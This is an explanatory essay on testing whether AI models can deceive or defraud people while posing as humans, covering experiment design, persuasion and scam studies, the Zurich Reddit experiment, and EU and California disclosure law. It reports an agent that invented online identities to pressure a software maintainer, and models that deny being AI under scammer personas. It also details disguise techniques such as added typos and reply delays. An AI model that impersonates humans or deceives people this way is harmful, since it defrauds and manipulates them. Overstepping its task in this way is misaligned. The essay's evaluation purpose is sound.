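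Adjusting the simulation until it matches real people in a disclosed test wouldn't solve this. In the invented figures for the dog at the clinic, 22% of readers pay when they believe an AI wrote the model's plea and 35% pay when they believe a human did. A tester could adjust simulated readers until 22% of them paid the Support Assistant, but if those readers ignored the source, 22% would also pay Anna. To find out whether simulated readers react to Anna as people do, the tester needs results from people who believed she was human.

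Once those results exist, simulated users could help extend them to new models or scripts. Until then, simulated users are more useful for finding which tactics a model tries than for estimating the effect of a disguise.

### Matching the test to the threat

Whether a disclosed test is good enough depends on what victims would believe in the situation that worries the tester. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the labelling experiments, most of which used older models.

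| Threat | Believed source | Closest current test | Likely error of a disclosed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open assistant that misleads its users | An AI that is there to help | Finance and health tasks of Akbulut and colleagues | Little, unless participants learn what the model is trying to do |
| A campaign bot that doesn't disclose what it is | An ordinary voter or campaigner | Political conversations of Hackenburg and colleagues | Probably a small underestimate for factual arguments, and a larger one for personal appeals |
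| A fraudster's impersonator | A particular human, such as Anna | None of these tests | Probably a large underestimate of payments, and possibly an overestimate of how much people confide |
| An agent that contacts strangers to complete its own task | One or more humans with no connection to an AI | Simulated environments | Probably an underestimate, of unknown size |

When a test discloses that messages come from an AI, participants know what users of an openly AI assistant would know about the source. The greater danger is that a consent form reveals the model's aim. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, telling people that a chatbot was trying to change their opinion roughly halved its effect. It probably matters less that participants have no history with the assistant. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people tended to rely heavily on the model from the start, and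 their reliance fell when they saw it make mistakes but did not grow when it was right. Each person had only five conversations, though, so months of reliable service might still make a difference.

Experiments that compared AI and human labels mostly found small differences, so a disclosed test gives a reasonable first estimate for the campaign bot. The main reason for caution is a finding by Ballot and colleagues that a human label added about 6 points among people who distrusted the COVID-19 vaccine. A campaign might well target such people.

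Telling participants that they are talking to an AI makes a test least useful when the AI is meant to impersonate a person. Evidence from games and sales calls suggests that people cooperate less with a partner they believe is a machine, but the bigger problem is that the story depends on the false identity. A chatbot that says it is an AI can still describe a sick dog, but it can't pose as the lonely 25-year-old who owns it. A tester would have to give it a different story, such as collecting money for the clinic, and would then be measuring a different fraud. If the fraudster wants secrets rather than money, the test may instead overestimate the fraud's success, because people seem to find it easier to admit embarrassing things to a machine.

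An agent may also deceive people when nobody has asked it to. In August 2026 the UK's AISI disclosed that an agent had done this to a real person during a cybersecurity test. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) quotes the institute's account, which says the agent invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a software project to accept its code.

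Someone who hears the same view from several apparent strangers may conclude that several people independently agree. A test that labels every message as coming from the same AI would remove that impression, and so miss part of what makes the deception work. Tests that use one-to-one conversations would also miss it, even if participants believed the model was human.

The experiments by Akbulut, Hackenburg, Liu and their colleagues also can't show how often an agent would try this, because the researchers gave every model its goal and told it to influence the participant. To find out, testers have to give an agent an ordinary task that deception would make easier and see what it does. They can use simulated strangers for this, provided the agent treats them as real.

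## Building a test in which people cannot tell model from human

To find out how much a model could collect while posing as Anna, a tester needs participants who talk to the model and believe it is a person. To compare the model with a human fraudster, the tester also needs other participants who talk to a real person with the same aim. Both groups should use an indistinguishable interface, one where people identify their partner as human or AI no better than by chance. Otherwise the groups will differ in what they believe about their partner as well as in the messages they read.

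### The partners and the chat window

The tester first recruits human partners, gives them the same goal as the model and pays them for reaching it. Who the tester recruits can change the result a great deal. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in text conversations about UK policies. The table shows how many points each kind of persuader moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a nonpolitical chat, and how many more points the models moved them.

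| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Effect on opinions | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | £12 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | £30 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | £30 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

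The top persuaders in every group except the random crowd workers could also win up to £1,000. A tester who hired random crowd workers would report twice as large a lead for the model as one who hired and coached debating champions.

None of these people are fraudsters, because a tester can't very well hire fraudsters. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance-scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors who had been forced to write the messages. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, for instance to polish messages, translate them or draft replies. A person writing unaided is therefore already a slightly outdated baseline for this kind of fraud.

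Next, the tester connects human and model partners to participants through the same chat window and the same waiting process. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues with human and AI advisers, the software gave people the model if it couldn't find them a human partner within three minutes, which happened to 66 of the 141 people who talked to the model. The model's advantage remained when the researchers left these people out, but in an undisclosed test, a long wait followed by a sudden connection could suggest that the partner is a model. Giving people the model when no human is available also weakens random assignment, since people who take part at quiet hours may differ from the rest. It would be safer to assign the type of partner first and make everyone wait.

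The tester then has to match reply time, length and style together, because similar reply times alone didn't disguise the model in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. Hackenburg and colleagues limited both speed and length in one version of their experiment. They drew each delay at random from a range centred on about 92 seconds, because people don't take the same time over every message. They also adjusted the model's instructions during the study to keep its messages near the length that debaters had written. The model averaged 55 words per message, against 54 for the debaters.

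Style takes more trial and error. The Turing tests described earlier showed that a paragraph of instructions about slang and personality can determine whether a model passes, so the tester should try several personas on people who won't take part in the main study.

### What the partner admits and what participants hear

Some participants will ask their partner whether it is an AI. The tester has to decide in advance whether the model will deny it, change the subject or admit it. Denying it is the realistic choice in a test of fraud.

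Gressel and colleagues gave three models a scammer's persona and asked each one five direct questions 20 times. None of the 300 replies disclosed that the sender was an AI. But some models in RealityTest sometimes did disclose this after a similar instruction, so a tester should check the model beforehand. If it sometimes discloses that it is an AI, it will do so mostly to people suspicious enough to ask, and removing those people would leave an unusually trusting group. Human partners need a rule too, since one who jokes about being a robot will spoil the comparison.

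The tester also has to choose what to tell participants about their partner at the start. Participants should be most convinced that the partner is human if the tester says it certainly is, but that's a lie whenever the partner is a model. The tester can honestly say that it could be either, and Dvorak and colleagues found that this kind of uncertainty reduced cooperation only a little in economic games. In a conversation, however, it may make people look for signs of a machine, which the man on the dating site isn't doing.

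One compromise is to not tell participants whether an AI is involved. *Who are you?* (2026) did this to test whether an AI could imitate a particular author. Participants interacted separately with the author and his AI impersonator, without knowing that one of them was an AI. A facilitator watched the AI sessions live and could stop a session if participants strayed into personal information or the model mentioned a friend's name. Testers who copy this design should have someone watch the human sessions too, in case supervision changes how the sessions run.

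If testers say nothing about who the partner is, participants rely on their own assumptions, and in an online study many people assume they are talking to a machine. Testers could instead make nine out of ten partners human and tell participants so. A participant who believes this starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the partner is an AI. By Bayes' rule, a clue that is four times as likely to come from a model as from a human raises that chance only to 31%. Testers don't have to lie about the odds, but they must pay for nine human conversations for each conversation with the model.

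### Recording what people believed

A yes-or-no question about whether the partner was human doesn't show how sure people were. In *IMPersona* (2025), participants talked either to someone they knew or to an AI imitating that person, and then rated their partner from 1 ("definitely AI") to 7 ("definitely human"). This scale records belief and confidence in one answer. *IMPersona* also told participants after each conversation whether their partner had been an AI. That is reasonable in a study of detection, but in a test of persuasion it would make people more suspicious in later conversations.

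The tester should ask the belief question after measuring the main outcome and before telling participants anything about the AI. In *Who are you?*, the researchers asked participants at the end of the interview whether they had suspected AI involvement, then read out a scripted explanation of the deception.

The tester can then check whether participants' beliefs differed between the groups. If people with a model as their partner are more likely to think that it's an AI, this will distort the comparison with human partners by roughly:

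distortion = difference in the share who believe "AI" × belief effect

In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, that difference was 41 percentage points. In the invented figures for the dog at the clinic, believing that an AI wrote the model's message lowers payments by 13 points. If both numbers held, the comparison would understate the model's effect by about 5 points. To keep the distortion below about 1 point, the shares would have to be within 8 points of each other. With shares near 30%, an equivalence test would need about 560 people per group to show this.

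Even if people do no better than chance at telling the model from a human, a tester should also report how many in each group believed that their partner was human. More than half of the people who talked to a human adviser in that experiment thought that they had an AI. If the model's messages had looked just like the humans', most participants would still have believed that they were dealing with a machine, and the experiment would have been no use for testing Anna.

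After the belief question, the tester debriefs the participants, which means explaining what was false and why.

### Seven days of friendly messages

Gressel and colleagues ran the closest experiment so far to Anna's fraud. Its 22 participants, mostly from a university community, agreed to join a study of how people form relationships online. For a week, each participant texted two partners on WhatsApp, each for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers presented both partners as people, but one was a model. The partners were of the opposite gender to the participant and kept the conversation platonic.

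The human and AI partners both followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks. The human partners came from the first author's university, had six hours of training and did this as part of their normal work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote most of the model's side, and GPT-4o summarised each day's messages so the model could refer back to them.

In a week-long conversation, a chatbot that only replied to messages would soon have looked odd. The researchers added software that broke replies into short bursts, loosened the punctuation, inserted small typos and waited up to several minutes before answering. Another component restarted the conversation after a long silence, unless the participant had already said goodnight. The model went offline overnight. The researchers also made its persona ill on the fourth day to encourage sympathy.

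On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform a real scammer would recommend. About 46% of participants (roughly 10 people) installed the app when the model asked, compared with 18% (roughly 4) when the human asked. Participants also reported more trust in the model overall (p = 0.007).

The numbers are too small to show how large the difference in compliance is. The 95% intervals for the compliance rates, calculated from these counts, run from about 27% to 65% for the model and from 7% to 39% for the humans. Since the same people dealt with both partners, the appropriate test uses only those who installed one app and not the other. Its p-value ranges from 0.03, if everyone who complied with the human also complied with the model (6 people against 0), to 0.18, if nobody complied with both (10 against 4). In addition,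 10 of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, for reasons the researchers describe as unrelated to the study.

Differences between the apps may explain part of the gap. The model recommended a productivity app, which its persona had mentioned two days earlier while describing how it was helping a friend. The human partners recommended a puzzle app with a different story. Partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants had good reason to think either app was safe. Both rates are therefore a poor guide to how many strangers would install something from Anna.

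#### What the gap measures

Participants heard the same thing about both partners, so the difference between 46% and 18% estimates the content effect. Content includes everything the model did differently, not only its wording. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model, and several praised it as a good listener. A human partner with other work to do might have struggled to be as attentive.

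The experiment can't show how many people would have installed the app if they had known the partner was an AI, because the researchers didn't vary what people believed about the partner. A tester could find out without human partners by giving everyone the model, presenting it to half of them as a person and to the other half as an AI, and comparing the two groups. Detecting a belief effect of 14 points, half the gap that Gressel and colleagues found, would take about 180 people per group. A tester would need human partners to learn whether the model outperforms people, or to make it true that some partners are human.

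The partners were also probably distinguishable. Some participants were suspicious at times during the week. One asked the model whether it was using AI to write its replies, and believed its answer that it was typing between work projects. But when the researchers revealed at the end that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one. A group of 22 people guessing at random would do that well about once in 16,500 attempts.

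Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, because oddities that participants had excused at the time looked like obvious signs once they knew about the AI. Hindsight bias can explain why participants felt they should have noticed, but it can't by itself explain how they identified the right partner. The two partners must have differed in ways that participants missed or explained away until they were told to look.

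The experiment therefore fails the strict standard for an indistinguishable interface, although it may still imitate fraud well. A fraud victim is not usually told that one of two new friends is a machine and asked to identify it. For a test of Anna, what the victim believes while deciding whether to pay matters more than how well he could identify her in a direct comparison. Ideally, a tester should measure both, by asking participants an open question about their partner before the reveal and asking them afterwards which of the two was the machine.

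### Games that reward suspicion

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at AISI, Gausen describes a much larger set of experiments. About 16,000 people played games of deception with AI systems and had an incentive to withhold information if their partner was an AI. Gausen reports that the systems were "superhuman" at extracting secrets.

AISI doesn't appear to have published a paper on these games, so the talk is the only public source for the result. It includes no success rates, model names or description of the human players the models beat. Without these details, readers can't judge how large the models' advantage was or what produced it, despite the impressive number of participants.

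The design is still worth copying, because it lets testers infer what people believe from what they do. Suppose that a player gains £1 by telling the secret to a human and loses £3 by telling it to an AI. A player who only cares about money should share the secret if:

chance that the partner is an AI < gain ÷ (gain + loss)

With these stakes, the limit is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. A player who shares the secret is in effect betting that the partner is human. Changing the stakes would show how confident different players are, which avoids some of the problems with asking people afterwards.

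The drawback is that a single result combines two abilities. A model could obtain more secrets because it seems more human, or because it is better at coaxing information out of people who aren't sure whether it is human. To tell which, testers would need to record separately whether players believed they were talking to a person. Players with a reason to look out for an AI are also more vigilant than most people in daily life, so the games may understate how easily a model passes as human when nobody is looking for an AI.

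AISI warns that people who don't know whether they are dealing with an AI may share sensitive information more freely. *It's Only a Computer* found that people were more willing to disclose personal information when they thought an interviewer was automated, which is a reason to expect the opposite. The games can't settle this because they penalise players for confiding in a machine. A tester would have to remove the penalty and vary only what participants believe about who they are talking to.

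### Three hidden players in Avalon

Group conversations create an extra problem because participants may count the people in the room. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, a study of the game Avalon. Four "Good" players try to complete a series of quests, while two "Evil" players, whose identities the others don't know, try to sabotage them.

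The researchers seated participants at separate computers in a laboratory. Each game had three human players and three AI players, whom the participants took for people. Three people in a room would have wondered who the other three players were, so the researchers ran two games at the same time. Participants saw six people in the room and six players in the game, and could assume that they were all playing together. The software split the AI players' comments into separate messages and delayed each one by five to seven seconds, as if somebody were typing.

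In 15 sessions with 44 participants in total, the researchers compared two AI team-mates. One was GRAIL, which combines a language model with a separate program that calculates how likely each player is to be Evil, and the other was OpenAI's o4-mini working alone. Good teams with GRAIL won 10 of their 15 games (67%), while those with o4-mini won 27% (p = 0.054). Participants rated GRAIL's comments as more helpful than those of human players, without knowing that they were comparing people with machines.

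These results concern how well AI players detect deception, since the two deceivers in each game were always human and the AI players were always on the Good side. The AI players' only deception was pretending to be people. Some participants noticed that they weren't human, which Rahimirad and colleagues partly blame on repetitive messages. Three copies of one system in one conversation are likely to sound alike, so a tester who wants to hide AI players would do better to include one per group or give each a different persona.

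The study doesn't report what share of participants became suspicious, so readers can't correct for their suspicions. To measure deception with Avalon, a tester would also have to put the model on the Evil side and compare it with human Evil players in otherwise similar games.

### What a disguise costs the model

Short, slow and slightly careless messages help a model pass as human, but may also make it less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues measured this loss of persuasiveness in their policy conversations. Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When they limited it to the debaters' length and speed, its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5), about 30% of the total. It was then no more persuasive than the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6).

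The limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more humanlike on a 100-point scale, but rated its arguments 11.8 points weaker and felt they had learned less by about the same amount. They also felt somewhat less understood. Conversations had just as many turns, so people leaving sooner doesn't explain why the AI lost its advantage.

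The researchers changed message length and speed together, and both may have affected how human the partner seemed, so the 4.2-point loss doesn't isolate the effect of shorter messages. If seeming more human made the AI more persuasive, the shorter messages must have reduced its persuasiveness by more than 4.2 points.

A tester who ran only the restricted version could therefore seriously understate what the model can do as an open assistant or a campaign chatbot. The restriction is realistic for Anna, though, because sending 294 words in under a second would soon reveal that she isn't a 25-year-old typing on her phone. A fraudster who wants the model to pass as human has to accept the same loss of persuasive power. The result is misleading if someone quotes it as the model's full persuasive power.

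The loss may also be smaller in friendships than in arguments about policy, because being kind to a lonely person doesn't require many checkable claims. In the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, the model kept its messages to 10 to 30 words, and people still trusted it more than its human counterparts.

Requests for money are harder to predict. Hackenburg and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model was told to use concrete facts about what donations achieve. It raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The researchers didn't repeat this experiment with the limits on length and speed, so nobody knows how much of the model's success depended on long messages.

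### Ways to recover the missing strength

One remedy is to also test the model in its natural style, with participants who know it's an AI. This free-style disclosed group shows what the model can do when its style doesn't have to match a human's. But comparing this group with a matched undisclosed group would mix the effect of style with the effect of belief. A third group, which gets the matched style and knows the partner is an AI, separates the two effects. The table shows invented payment rates for the dog's operation, using the earlier figures for the matched style.

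| Model's style | Participants believe it is an AI | Participants believe it is human |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 30% | Few would believe it |
| Matched to a human's | 22% | 35% |

Matching the style lowers the share of people the model collects from by 8 points (first column), and passing as human raises it by 13 (bottom row). If the two effects add up, a model that could write freely and still pass as human would collect from 30 + 13 = 43% of people. A tester can't check this in a chat window, because the top right group is nearly impossible to create, and style and belief might interact. The 43% is therefore best used as a rough upper figure next to the measured 35%.

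This is probably the best remedy for most testers because it needs no additional human partners. However, it requires paying for a third group, and the extra estimate is no more reliable than the assumption behind it.

Coaching humans to write like models is less promising. Hackenburg and colleagues tried something similar with 43 of their debaters. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see its instructions, and look up what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they wrote about 10 more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but from a very low starting point. Their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 point, which chance could explain (−0.5 to 2.5).

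Coaching strengthens the human baseline, which is useful in itself, but coached people's messages were still nowhere near as long as the model's. If they had been, participants might have taken the humans for machines too, and been unable to tell the two kinds of partner apart for that reason.

Asking both partners to write at length avoids this if long messages are normal in the medium. At the debaters' pace of 54 words in 95 seconds, a 294-word message takes almost nine minutes. In a 14-minute chat, that leaves time for one reply. In an email exchange with hours between messages, neither the length nor the delay would look strange, and the human partners could look up facts before answering. At £30 an hour, writing six such messages would cost about £26, not including research time.

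The result would apply to fraud by email or letter, where the writer has no need to be brief. It would apply less to a dating app. Over several days, participants would have time to show the messages to a friend. Testers would also have to stop the human partners from using a chatbot to write their messages, or state openly that the baseline includes chatbot help, which the scam operations already use.

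### When the partner speaks

A phone call removes much of the disadvantage humans have when typing. In the time a debater took to type 54 words, someone speaking at an ordinary 150 words a minute would have said nearly 240. The model can still produce facts faster than most people can recall them, but a listener has to take them in at the speed of speech, and few callers can talk for two minutes without being interrupted. The model's lead over expert humans might well be smaller by phone than by text.

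Matching the model to human callers is harder in voice tests than in text tests. As well as length and style, the tester has to match the sound of the voice, the pause before each answer, the background noise and the reaction to interruptions. Running every voice through the same voice-changing software would hide some differences, but it could also make the human callers sound artificial. Participants would then be unable to tell the callers apart but would suspect all of them of being AI.

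*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an experiment on "vishing", or fraud by phone call. Participants played a secretary at an invented company and received company information, some of it sensitive. An AI system then phoned them. In one scenario, it posed as an IT support specialist and tried to get the secretary's username and password. Participants didn't know that the caller was automated or what its goal was.

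Invented secrets let a tester see whether people give away a password without putting a real one at risk. But the person playing the secretary has nothing to lose, and may be more careless with an imaginary password than with a real one. The researchers told the first group only to play the role and behave professionally, which at least avoided warning them. A tester could make the role more realistic by paying participants one bonus for each secret they keep and another for helping callers with genuine requests. Participants who refused to talk to anyone would then lose the second bonus, just as a real secretary who did so would lose her job.

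## Consent, debriefing and disclosure law

A tester who has Anna's messages, a matched chat window and willing participants still has to justify deceiving them. Researchers normally have to tell people what a study involves before they agree to take part, and a participant who thinks Anna is a real woman doesn't know what he has agreed to.

### When researchers may deceive people

Ethics codes allow some deception, and the American Psychological Association's is typical. Psychologists may deceive participants only if the study is likely to be valuable and no honest method would work. They may not deceive participants in research they could reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, no later than the end of data collection, and let people withdraw their data. An ethics committee usually has to approve the plan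 before the study starts.

Whether a test needs to hide the AI depends on the threat being tested. A test of an openly artificial assistant doesn't need to, because the assistant's real users would know it was an AI. A test of Anna has a much stronger case for hiding the AI, but that doesn't justify every other lie she might tell. Gressel and colleagues needed participants to believe that both of their WhatsApp partners were people. It is less clear that they needed the model's persona to fall ill on the fourth day, although real scammers do use such stories.

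The risk rises with the length of the relationship. Returning a £1 bonus at the end doesn't undo the harm if someone has confided in a friend who turns out not to exist, so a week of intimate conversation isn't low-risk just because little money is at stake. A careful tester would exclude people who have recently lost a partner or fallen for a scam, and would have a monitor who can stop a conversation.

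An internal review board chaired by independent academics supervised the manipulation experiments that Akbulut and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind. The researchers debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory comprehension quiz. The quiz is worth copying because people in online studies often click past text. After a test that conceals the use of AI, the debriefing should also identify any claims the model invented, because participants may otherwise keep repeating them.

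The right to withdraw data can bias the measured rate of payment, because participants who paid may feel the most foolish and so be the most likely to withdraw. Suppose 63 of 180 participants (35%) send Anna money and ten of them then withdraw their data. The measured rate falls to 53 of 170, or 31%. The tester can't refuse the withdrawals, but can report how many there were in each group and how much they could have changed the result.

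### Four consent arrangements

A tester can falsely state that the partner is human, say nothing about it, say that the partner may be a person or an AI, or ask people to consent in advance to a deception that the tester will explain later. These arrangements lead to different beliefs and so to different results. In the invented figures for the dog at the clinic, 35% of people pay the model if they are sure it is human and 22% if they are sure it is an AI. If payments fall in proportion to suspicion, then:

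payment rate = 35% − 13 points × average chance that participants give to an AI

The table combines this formula with beliefs from earlier experiments. For the two honest statements, it assumes that participants accept the stated odds and notice no further clues.

| What participants hear | Basis for the estimate | Chance given to an AI | Payment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your partner is a person" | About a third doubted this in the debates run by Ballot and colleagues | 33% | 30.7% |
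| Nothing | 53% of people with a human adviser took it for an AI in the experiment by Jones and colleagues | 53% | 28.1% |
| "A person or an AI", in equal numbers | Stated odds | 50% | 28.5% |
| "A person or an AI", with nine people for every AI | Stated odds | 10% | 33.7% |
| "We will mislead you about something" | Depends on what they hear next | Unknown | Unknown |

The false statement is the most serious deception and may not work best. It can also harm other researchers' work, because people who learn that researchers lied to them in one study may distrust the next. Many experimental economists refuse to deceive participants at all for this reason.

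Saying nothing about whether a message comes from an AI may seem honest, but it can still mislead participants. Rahimirad and colleagues, for example, arranged their Avalon games so that participants would assume every player was human. If Anna introduces herself as a 25-year-old, that is false even if the researchers say nothing. How silence affects what participants believe also depends on the setting, as the earlier comparison of emails and chat windows showed.

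Telling participants that their partner may be a person or an AI lets them decline the part of the study they are most likely to object to, though it probably also makes them more watchful. It doesn't cover every deception. If a participant asks Anna whether she is human and the model answers yes, that is still a lie, and the ethics committee needs to know about it.

US federal rules give advance consent to deception some standing. They exempt certain brief, harmless behavioural studies from the usual review requirements, but a study that deceives people about its nature or purpose qualifies only if they have agreed beforehand to be misled or kept unaware. A week-long friendship that ends in a simulated fraud would hardly count as brief and harmless, so it would need the usual review anyway. Warning participants about deception may also make them suspect their human partners, which would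 lower payments in both groups. A delay between consent and the study should help, because someone who agrees in January to an unspecified deception during the next six months may not be thinking about it when Anna writes in April.

For most tests of fraud, the best choice is probably to get consent in advance and tell participants the true odds, with a human partner more likely than an AI. A tester who suspects that this wording still makes people too cautious could give the false statement to a small, randomly chosen group and measure the difference. That would need its own approval, but it would deceive far fewer people than giving the false statement to everyone.

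### The experiment on r/changemyview

Researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on r/changemyview without asking for consent. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that the team posted from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* puts the total at more than 1,700 comments.

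The moderators revealed the experiment on 26 April 2025, in a post reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of the identities the accounts claimed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators did not know about the project while it was running.

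404 Media broke the story in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Administrata's repost quotes the researchers as counting 137 deltas and more than 20,000 upvotes, or roughly one delta for every dozen comments. Their draft paper claimed that its AI had "substantially surpassed human performance", and PC Gamer reported that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people.

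One strength of the study is that the deltas came from people who had posted their own opinions and had no reason to think they were in a study. But the AI was compared with ordinary forum users, who had no instructions to win deltas and may not have tried very hard. The AI could also invent a life story to suit the argument, so the result can't separate the effect of good arguments from that of false testimony. None of the comments were labeled as AI-written, so the result also can't show how readers would have responded if they had known.

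#### The researchers' defence

The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules and apologised. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They had also chosen a forum where people ask for arguments against their own views.

This defence is partly convincing. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone, but that method couldn't show whether a reply changed the original poster's mind. Laboratory studies also struggle to find participants who don't suspect an AI, and a malicious operator could run the same accounts without telling anybody afterwards.

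The argument that the researchers had no alternative is weaker. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand, and listed studies the forum had taken part in. The team could have asked for volunteers willing to be misled at some point in the following months. Volunteers might have been warier than other members, and the moderators might have refused, but the likelihood of a refusal was a poor reason not to ask them.

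Testing an AI's arguments did not require it to pose as a rape victim. Real survivors may have read the AI's comment and answered with experiences of their own. Checking comments for harmful wording does little to prevent this harm, which comes from the false identity. Nobody could decline to take part, and anyone who had left the forum by April might never have learned of the experiment. The experiment also gave other members more reason to wonder whether the people they debated were real.

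#### The university and the paper

The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The faculty's ethics commission replied that it had investigated and that the lead researcher had received a formal warning. It said that it had no power to block publication and that doing so would be disproportionate, because the project "yields important insights" and the risks were minimal.

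The researchers had cited ethics approval in their defence, but the university later told Retraction Watch that the ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging. The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice wasn't legally binding. The university said it would review such projects more strictly in future and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

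Ben Lee, Reddit's most senior lawyer, condemned the experiment on moral and legal grounds, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Reddit banned the accounts, and 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the company was considering legal action. A university spokesperson told Engadget that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish (*Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025). By 30 April their draft was no longer publicly available from its original link.

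The participants therefore bore the risks of a study whose results were never peer reviewed. A tester who skips consent to get more realistic data may be unable to publish that data.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system". A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under their own name. The duty doesn't apply to a deployer, who merely uses the system in a professional capacity. It can apply to providers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

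Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires disclosure by the first interaction, so a debriefing at the end of a study doesn't satisfy it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The EU amended the Act shortly before these duties began. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July. The regulation did not change Article 50(1). In the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, only the paragraph on codes of practice is marked as amended. A grace period for older systems covered only the machine-readable marking of AI output and ended on 2 December 2026.

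Providers don't have to tell people that they are interacting with an AI when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this exception to cases with almost no doubt. The exception can't apply to a test meant to make the AI hard to recognise. The guidelines also say that a system should disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks about its nature.

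A label alone may achieve little where people already recognise the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest adding the kind of information the EU already requires in political advertisements, which must name their sponsors. They would also require a persuasive chatbot to disclose its aim and instructions, and would make that disclosure binding and auditable so that operators can't invent a harmless purpose.

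Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, meaning generated or altered images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic. The Commission reads this definition to include depictions of people who could plausibly exist, so a generated photograph of Anna, or a generated voice on the phone, might count even if she resembles nobody real. Her private text messages wouldn't be covered, because the article's rule for text applies only to material published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

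#### Would a developer's hidden test be exempt?

Article 2(6) is one of two relevant exemptions. It exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output, from the Act. In the Commission's example, which is close to an undisclosed test, researchers who build a system to investigate whether people can tell a speaking AI from a human don't have to tell participants that it is an AI. If they also put the system into service for another purpose, the duty to disclose applies.

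Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market or goes into service, but the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Article 60 sets out a separate scheme for such testing, but only for high-risk systems, and Article 61 requires participants' informed consent. The scheme offers no obvious way to hide from participants that they are dealing with an AI.

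Article 50 therefore probably doesn't require a developer to disclose the AI when testing an unreleased model on volunteers, with invented money or secrets on a closed research site. If the model is already on sale, the developer can argue that Anna is a new system built only for the study, since Article 50 applies to systems rather than to the models inside them. That argument seems reasonable when the persona, software and chat window exist only for research. It would be weak if the developer removed the AI label from a commercial chatbot to study its customers.

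The law is unclear for cases between these. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* argues that neither "sole purpose" nor real-world testing is clearly defined. A week of WhatsApp messages looks much more like real-world testing than a trivia game does. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A repeat of the Reddit experiment might escape Article 50. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover real-world testing, but Article 2(6) has no such limit, so researchers could argue that they had built their bots solely for science. Even if they were right, being exempt from labelling an AI would not permit them to experiment on people without consent. They would still have to follow data protection law, and Recital 25 of the Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for research to follow recognised ethical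 standards.

### California's narrower law

Gausen and colleagues describe the EU's AI Act and California's BOT Act together as requiring AI systems to identify themselves. The California law, as enacted in 2018 and in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, but only if whoever uses the bot also means to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a commercial sale or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable.

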